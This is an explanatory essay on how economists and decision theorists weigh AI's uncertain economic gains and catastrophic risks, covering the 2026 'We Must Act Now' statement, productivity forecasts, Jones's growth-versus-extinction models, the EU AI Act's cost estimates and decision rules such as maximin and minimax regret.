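# Weighing the costs and benefits of AI under uncertainty, and whether public deliberation should wait for evidence

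## What is being weighed, and what does it mean to wait?

Most of the gains and harms that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI) have yet to arrive, and experts disagree about how large either will be. Anyone who makes AI policy must either weigh effects that nobody has observed or wait until they appear. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers addressed this choice in a public statement, "We Must Act Now". Four economists organised it: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that tests AI models. Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signatories, according to the organisers' release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

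The signatories include Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, which put the number of names close to 2,000 within days. Executives of the AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to head Anthropic's work on the economics of advanced AI (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

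The signatories of the four-sentence text write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of "transformative AI", AI powerful enough to cause such a change, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer the technology to complement people and benefit society. Critics, including the economist John Cochrane on a Cato Institute podcast, replied that nobody should act before the effects appear.

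The claims about the future all use "may" or "could". The signatories don't assign a probability to any of these claims, but the usual method for weighing a policy requires one.

### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up the gains and losses of each option in a common unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. When an option's outcome depends on chance, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the option's expected value.

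Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding lunch and can hire a marquee for $400. Without one, rain would cost them $1,500 in spoiled food and a last-minute room. The weather service gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, so going without the marquee has an expected value of 0.3 × (−$1,500) + 0.7 × $0 = −$450. Hiring it costs $400 whatever the weather, which is better by $50. A drop in the chance of rain to 20 per cent reverses the decision, because going without then has an expected value of −$300, which is $100 better than hiring the marquee.

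Each couple will lose either nothing or $1,500 on the day, and the $450 is an average over many such weddings. Expected value is therefore a natural guide for someone who repeatedly faces the same sort of gamble, such as an insurer. It is a more debatable guide for a choice that arises only once, and a country goes through the arrival of AI only once.

An agency considering a compulsory safety test for new AI models would do the same calculation with more entries. It would compare the cost of the tests, plus the value lost when products arrive late or never, with the harms the tests would prevent, each multiplied by its probability. The agency would also need a model of how far testing reduces those harms (the couple simply assumed that canvas keeps out rain) and a price for each outcome, including outcomes that nobody buys or sells.

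### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Bun (2023) summarises the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that people face risk when they know or can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, and uncertainty when they cannot do so with any accuracy. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Bun adds that cost-benefit analysis suits risk but may be unreliable or unusable under uncertainty.

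Some questions about AI are questions of risk. An insurer that has run its claim-reading software on 100,000 old claims can count how often the software misread one and expect a similar rate next month, as long as neither the software nor the claims change much. The couple's marquee is also a question of risk, since the weather service has decades of wet and dry days to count.

AI could leave a country with more jobs, fewer, or about the same number, but nobody has reliable odds for these outcomes. About a month before the July statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists which they expected. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. Five out of sixteen does not mean a 31 per cent chance of net losses, because it is a share of opinions and there is no series of earlier AI transitions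 to check it against. The same caution applies to a single expert's forecast. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of the signatories, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 per cent job displacement within the next decade is likely. Some decision theorists would accept that as a probability, on the ground that anyone prepared to bet can always name one. But two well-informed people may name very different figures, with no common record to settle which is better.

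So far, only the probabilities have been unknown. In deep uncertainty, people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that links actions to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. The jobs question is an example because the economists disagree about how the economy works. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, sorts participants in the debate into the excited, the patient and the alarmed. These groups disagree about when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. Acemoglu is in the patient camp and Korinek in the alarmed one, yet both signed the July statement, so a signature does not show what the signatory expects.

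Even the measurements are uncertain. Labour economists often start from a job's "exposure" to AI, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of scoring it. Two use data on what people actually do with AI, one with Anthropic's Claude and the other with Microsoft's Copilot. The third uses experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace in theory, the fourth uses ChatGPT's own ratings of its usefulness for each task, and the fifth uses the AI skills that employers mention in job adverts. Slok found that the scores diverge most for the occupations that people most often name as threatened, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A cost-benefit table for those workers would therefore depend on which score the analyst picked, even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

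People also disagree about value, including whether replacing human labour counts as a harm or a source of gains. Acemoglu, in a post quoted by Axios, describes the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) as in effect an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work, which he counts as a harm. Ryan Bourne, the host of the Cato Institute podcast, points out that much of the long-run growth in productivity has come from machines replacing labour, and worries about a policy that would try to prevent it.

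Deep uncertainty also covers the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, since there are no past cases to count and researchers dispute the mechanism. It includes effects that nobody has thought of yet. Bun uses the term radical uncertainty, from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, for situations in which people cannot list the possible outcomes, and argues that AI policy mostly faces this kind. This is the extreme case of a missing model, because the analyst cannot tell how many outcomes are missing.

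### The Collingridge dilemma

As people use a technology, they learn more about its effects, and some of the deep uncertainty becomes ordinary risk. But the technology also becomes harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when society can still control a technology, people know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

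The first half is an information problem. Studying the technology by itself cannot solve it, because many of the effects do not exist until people have bought the technology, found uses for it and arranged their lives and businesses around it. The same process creates the second half, a power problem, because those people now have money and jobs at stake and will defend them. Entrenchment is this growth of habits, investments and interests that make a technology hard to change. For example, if a firm stopped training junior staff because software did their work, ten years later it would have few senior people who had learned the trade without the software, and it could not reverse the decision just by cancelling its subscription.

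Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, the large sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws on forty years of environmental and safety regulation to reject reading his dilemma as a law. Such a law would make all control of technology futile, since action would always come too early or too late. Many new technologies do their damage through familiar mechanisms. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can know a lot about its harms from the start. The article also identifies types of risk that have proved harder to manage, including those that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond, and those from capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. AI's effects on work look closer to these than to the risks from engine emissions.

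The tension that the dilemma describes is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Writers on AI policy now discuss a closely related problem called the "evidence dilemma".

### What waiting can postpone

People who want society to wait may want to put off discussion, research and measurement, or commitment. An argument for delaying one of these may fail for the others.

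Discussion here means informed public deliberation among citizens, experts and officials about what to do. It takes time and attention, and research and measurement cost money, but none of these commits anyone to a course of action. One example of measurement is the Canaries Dashboard, which Brynjolfsson runs with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. According to Lichtenberg, it tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in near-real time, so it can show a change among young workers in exposed jobs even when national totals have barely moved.

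A commitment is a rule, investment or deployment that is hard to undo. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a commentary on the July statement, mentions two proposals from American politicians that would qualify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, and Representative Greg Casar has proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Companies also make commitments, as when a developer builds a data centre or a bank reorganises its staff around AI, and they may do so while the government is still waiting.

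Some policies also serve as research. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends both better data and pilots of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take one that pays less. A pilot spends public money on real people, but it is small, can have an end date, and produces evidence.

The couple planning the wedding lunch can easily keep all three separate. They can discuss what they would do if it rained. They can check the forecast every morning and ask the marquee firm about prices. Paying a non-refundable deposit is a separate step, and a good reason to delay it until Thursday doesn't justify delaying the discussion.

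The case against early commitment to an AI policy usually rests on two premises, that people do not yet know the effects and that a mistaken rule would be hard to reverse. Only the first applies to discussion, so anyone who wants to delay discussion too needs another premise. Critics of the July statement have offered some. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* warns that politicians may miss the careful wording, hear only the urgency and pass whatever measure is nearest to hand. On that view, discussion leads to commitment even if the participants don't want it to. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, objects in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that the signatories put the risks before the benefits when AI already has a poor public image. Both objections are claims about how politicians and the public react. They do not follow from ignorance about AI, and evidence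 could support or undermine them.

People can also want to talk or measure now without wanting rules now. McAfee, for example, rewrote the statement instead of signing it. He kept the call to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI" but replaced the call for steering with one to build the capabilities to respond quickly once problems arrive.

By these distinctions, the signatories of the July statement are clearly asking for research. They also ask for commitment, since guardrails and institutions are built to last, but only in outline, since the text names none in particular. That vagueness kept some people from signing. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economist Noah Smith explains that he declined because his name might later lend support to policies he had never seen. The organisers emphasise different things. In the Stanford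 Digital Economy Lab release, Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" and that societies cannot improvise their institutions halfway through the change, while Cunningham asks for a coordinated effort to clarify a confusing situation. Brynjolfsson named better data as one of his highest priorities, according to Platformer. The statement's four sentences address economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and do not mention public deliberation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, raised it in a separate statement carried by ABC News, calling for "collective, democratic choices" about AI instead of leaving the outcome to market forces.

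## What do cost-benefit estimates for AI say, and why do they differ?

Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy range from less than 1 per cent over a decade to a doubling of output every year. Several use the same short formula, so a reader can trace their differences to particular inputs. The forecasts count only benefits, but a smaller group of papers weighs economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone, and officials have estimated what particular rules would cost.

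### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem (1978), according to which a small cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 1 per cent of GDP and software cuts its cost by 30 per cent, productivity rises by 0.3 per cent.

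MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four inputs Acemoglu used to estimate AI's effect on productivity. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of GDP. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks. On those automated tasks, AI saves an average of 27 per cent of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the tasks' value. Multiplying the four inputs gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

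The 27 per cent saving comes from early studies of call centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on complex work that depends on context, according to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Two years of new models have not changed his estimate much. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts it at roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade.

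Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 per cent, ten times as much. The newest inputs come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute. It describes three scenarios for the years to 2030 and defines its inputs slightly differently from Acemoglu.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
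|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

*Measured in logarithms; the equivalent cuts in cost are 26, 36 and 55 per cent.

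The largest source of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is the share of tasks that AI could affect. Raising that input from 20 to 60 per cent lifts Acemoglu's result to 2.0 per cent, whereas raising only the cost saving to 40 per cent lifts it to 1.0 per cent. Experiments that time workers with and without AI measure the cost saving, which makes the least difference of the three inputs on which these economists seriously disagree, so more such experiments may not settle the question.

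*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much an estimate can depend on how one input is handled. It replaces Acemoglu's 27 per cent cost saving with 175.1 per cent, a productivity gain projected from experiments in which people used language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Multiplying this by an affected share of 19.9 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent gives a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years. But the calculation omits the share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate, which Acemoglu puts at 23 per cent. Including it reduces the result to 4.6 per cent. The calculation also treats the 175.1 per cent as a cost saving, although no cost can fall by more than 100 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 per cent, and using that figure reduces the gain further, to 1.7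 per cent.

### From productivity to growth

GDP can rise by more than TFP, partly because a more productive economy attracts more investment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports three scenarios for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 per cent of all tasks and GDP is 1.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 per cent of tasks, GDP is 8.3 per cent larger and unemployment is 4.6 per cent. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32 per cent larger and growing at 15 per cent a year, and nearly 12 per cent of workers are unemployed.

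Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet and describes the extreme one as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The scenarios illustrate a model and are not forecasts, so a policymaker who wants an expected value has to supply the probabilities. Assigning 65 per cent to the modest scenario, 30 per cent to the substantial one and 5 per cent to the extreme one gives an expected GDP gain of 5.1 per cent. Moving 15 percentage points from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the expected gain to 9.7 per cent. The researchers also surveyed American adults, whose views varied widely. The median answers matched the substantial scenario.

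*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects higher growth figures, including some from people at AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 per cent a year and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely. Even their baseline is far above the historical American rate of about 2 per cent per person.

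Most people whom researchers have surveyed expect less than any of this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, against a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0 per cent. Over ten years, the extra half a percentage point a year would make the economy about 5 per cent larger, several times Acemoglu's figure. The agreement between the groups is surprising given how loudly some of their members disagree, though the medians don't show the respondents who expect explosive growth or those who expect AI to add none.

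### Growth against survival

The growth forecasts above leave out the risk of catastrophe. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, had included it in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent for each year that society uses it, and that each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. He then asks how long society should keep using it.

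The calculation values human life using American estimates of about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing that value is an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so starting is worthwhile. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is 12 per cent at the outset and society should never start.

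How soon people reach that stopping point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times today's level, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time.

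When γ is 2, extra consumption soon adds very little to welfare. With today's consumption set at 1, Jones's formula for welfare becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Welfare is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it can never exceed 7. Although the AI is the same as in the previous case, society should now stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

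Jones then considers a single gamble in which using AI either kills everyone at once, with some probability, or permanently speeds up growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits, including a case in which AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
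|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1 per cent figure can be derived in two steps. Unlimited consumption raises welfare from 6 to 7, so a one-in-seven chance of losing everything would cancel the gain. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once future years are discounted, so a one-in-fourteen chance, or 7.1 per cent, is enough to cancel the rest.

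Longer lives change the result so much because they are not subject to the same diminishing returns as consumption. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying, so they trade off directly. Giving more weight to the distant future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

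These percentages do not measure how dangerous AI is. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. The only choice in the model is whether to use AI, with no option to make it safer first.

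### What it is worth to lower the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) addresses that last omission, taking it as given that companies will develop AI and asking what share of GDP should go to reducing the danger. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones acknowledges that the comparison has many limits and that nobody showed 4 per cent was the right amount.

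American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Whether spending that much is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety work could lower that risk to 0.5 per cent at most, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent.

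In a rough version of the formula, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption after an adjustment for age and discounting, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1.2 years. Safety work can remove half of that risk, which is worth 0.6 years. Subtracting a term for the limited effectiveness of spending, 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, leaves 0.4, or 40 per cent of GDP every year. The approximation fails at such a high level of spending, and the exact solution is 15.8 per cent. If the risk is 0.5 per cent instead, the exact solution falls to 8.3 per cent.

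The same formula can also give a best level of spending of zero. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, removing the part that spending can remove is worth only 0.06 years of consumption, less than the 0.2 that the formula subtracts. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average also depends on the ranges that Jones chose for the inputs. The least certain input is probably the effectiveness of spending, because there is no past extinction risk from AI on which to measure the effect of safety work.

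None of these calculations includes any value for people not yet born. Adding one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, without any special concern for the far future.

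### The official estimate for the EU AI Act

Governments rarely attempt estimates this broad. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published an impact assessment, as it does for most major EU laws. The act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the assessment estimated the cost of each duty. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500, and users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission estimated that total compliance costs would be €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

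The assessment gives a fairly detailed estimate of compliance costs but no comparable total for the benefits. It describes safer products, better protection of fundamental rights and greater legal certainty for companies, but doesn't estimate in euros the harm that the law would prevent. The compliance figures also exclude the value of products that developers might delay or abandon.

Even the cost estimates were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, calculated in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the cost study behind the assessment, replied that the Center had misused the study's figures. They said the Center had taken a cost rate meant for high-risk systems at firms with no existing controls and applied it far too widely.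 Both sides used the same study but disagreed about how many systems the law would cover and what firms would have done without it, neither of which concerns how dangerous AI is.

### From code written to software used

Programming should be an easier case, because AI tools are widely used and computers record much of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

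Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI caused a 46 per cent increase. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising as they used them more, so a study that ended after a month would have missed most of the gain. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

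The extra code also needed checking. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in five years. The researchers also checked whether developers were inflating their numbers and found little sign of it, but they note that these checks "do not show the value of the added code".

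Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied AI's effects on both coding and finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. Many more new apps appeared in app stores, but without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes, testing and finding out what users want.

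An analyst filling in Acemoglu's formula would have to choose one of these figures. If developers' hours stay the same, 180 per cent more coding means 64 per cent less labour for each unit of code, while 30 per cent more releases means 23 per cent less labour for each release. The second figure is close to the 27 per cent that Acemoglu assumed. An estimate based on downloads would show hardly any gain, but downloads are also a poor measure of value because they miss software that companies write for their own use and improvements to apps that people already have.

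There is also no good reason to treat today's figure as final. Demirer expects better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks, and companies may reorganise around the tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues review the national data and judge AI's effect on productivity growth to be small so far. That finding is consistent both with the effect staying small and with it growing rapidly later.

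### Facts, models and values

Some of these disagreements concern facts that people could in principle observe, such as how many tasks firms automate, how much each one saves and how many systems fall under the AI Act. Better data would narrow the range of estimates. The chance of extinction is also a matter of fact, but estimates of it rest only on opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are well above the 1 per cent in the baseline.

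Other disagreements are about how the economy works, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's formula leaves out the ways AI could matter most, especially through research. On this view, adding up savings on existing tasks misses new products and faster discovery. Wider use of AI in research could, in the critic's view, double the rate of productivity growth.

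Economists who stress bottlenecks reach the opposite conclusion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from the others. If writing a program and testing it each take five days, an AI that writes instantly still leaves five days of testing, and output only doubles. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but still expect single-digit economic growth.

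Analysts' values affect what they count and how much weight they give it. Economists can estimate γ from the risks that workers accept for higher pay, so its value is partly an empirical question. But using it to decide whether a society should risk extinction is a moral choice, as is deciding how much weight to give people not yet born. The Commission had no market price for a job applicant's right to fair treatment, so any figure it chose would have been a judgement about how much that right matters.

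Another such question is who receives the gains. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent while GDP ends up 32 per cent larger than without AI. Workers as a group would then earn about 1 per cent less than without AI, and practically all the extra income would go to the owners of capital. A cost-benefit analysis that only adds up dollars would record a gain of 32 per cent. Attitudes to risk would also differ between people. In Jones's model of growth and survival, people with low consumption have more reason than the rich to accept a gamble on AI, because additional income is worth more to them.

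## How can one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome, so Jones had to make up the yearly risk of extinction. Decision theorists have also developed rules that use no probabilities, only a payoff for each option in each possible future. These rules often lead to different choices, as a small example shows.

Suppose a government can allow fast deployment of a powerful new AI system, require staged deployment (a few users first, then wider release if nothing goes wrong), or order a halt. The government considers a benign future, a mixed one, and a severe one in which the system does great damage. The payoffs in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars relative to today.

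| | Benign future | Mixed future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deployment | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Staged deployment | 70 | 25 | −40 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Practically every decision theorist would discard an option if another were at least as good in every future and better in at least one. That test rules out none of the options here, because fast deployment does best in the benign future, staged deployment in the mixed one and a halt in the severe one. The government therefore needs another rule.

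### Working through the rules

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −200 for fast deployment, −40 for staged deployment and 0 for a halt, so the maximin choice is the halt. This result depends only on the severe column, so it would be the same whether the benign payoff from fast deployment were 100 or 100,000.

According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), the statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book, and Leonard Savage criticised its pessimism in a review a year later. Savage proposed comparing options by their regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same future. In the benign future, for example, staged deployment yields 70 and fast deployment yields 100, so staged deployment has a regret of 30. The minimax regret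 rule chooses the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

| Regret | Benign future | Mixed future | Severe future | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deployment | 0 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Staged deployment | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt | 100 | 25 | 0 | 100 |

Staged deployment wins easily. The halt does badly because this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, which maximin does not.

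Minimax regret is useful where experts have many models and no agreed way to rank them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 climate-economy model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked the policies by their largest regret. It concluded that guarding against the wrong model calls for faster cuts in emissions. AI policy has far fewer worked-out models to compare.

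The minimax-regret rule can also recommend splitting a population between two options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) works this out for medical treatment. Suppose existing care cures between 50 and 60 per cent of patients and an AI-designed drug cures between 30 and 90 per cent. Maximin keeps everyone on existing care, because its worst case is better (50 per cent against 30). The largest regret is 40 percentage points if everyone stays on existing care and 30 if everyone takes the drug. Under Manski's formula, 40 ÷ (40 + 30), or 57 per cent, of patients get the drug, which cuts the largest regret to 17 points. A health service can divide its patients this way, but a developer cannot limit an AI model to a fraction of the population once anyone can download it.

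The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between judging options by their best outcomes and judging them by their worst. The chooser puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on each option's best outcome and the remaining weight on its worst. Fast deployment then scores 300*w* − 200, staged deployment 110*w* − 40 and the halt 0. With *w* at one half, the scores are −50, 15 and 0. Staged deployment scores highest whenever *w* lies between about 0.36 and 0.84, so both fairly pessimistic and fairly optimistic people would choose it. The rule's drawback is that it ignores outcomes between the extremes, such as staged deployment's 25 in the mixed future.

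Another old idea is to treat every future as equally likely when nobody has a reason to think otherwise. Fast deployment then averages −26.7, staged deployment 18.3 and the halt 0, so staged deployment wins again. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If the analyst splits the severe future into three (an accident, deliberate misuse and a loss of control), each with the severe future's payoffs, all five futures have a 20 per cent probability. Staged deployment now averages −5 and the halt wins, although nothing about the world has changed. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein calls this principle "essentially arbitrary" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), since ignorance gives no more reason to assume equal probabilities than any others.

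The government might instead trust advisers who put the probabilities at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Fast deployment then has an expected value of 89.8, compared with 64.85 for staged deployment. So the same nine payoffs can justify any of the three options, depending on the decision rule and the probabilities.

### Ambiguity aversion and sets of probabilities

Many people prefer known risks to unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The legal scholar Daniel Farber describes the classic experiment in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022). One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the urn with the known mix whether they are betting on red or blue. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices. Someone who avoids that urn when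 betting on red seems to think that fewer than half of its balls are red. But then more than half must be blue, so the same person should prefer that urn when betting on blue.

Farber accepts that this may be irrational in a laboratory, where the subjects know what the urns could contain, but thinks it is more reasonable outside one. When two models give completely different answers, perhaps nobody understands the situation, and both models could be wrong. In the experiment, this would be like suspecting that the urn also holds green balls, or that the experimenter might not pay.

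One way to allow for this caution is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the government's advisers agree that the mixed future has a 10 per cent chance, but will say only that the chance of the severe future is between 1 and 30 per cent. The expected value of fast deployment then ranges from 89 down to 2, and that of staged deployment from 64.4 down to 32.5. A cautious government can choose the option with the highest minimum, which is staged deployment. If the advisers narrowed their range to between 1 and 10 per cent, the minimum would be 62 for fast deployment and 54.5 for staged, so the government would choose fast deployment. It would choose the halt only if the range extended to about 60 per cent.

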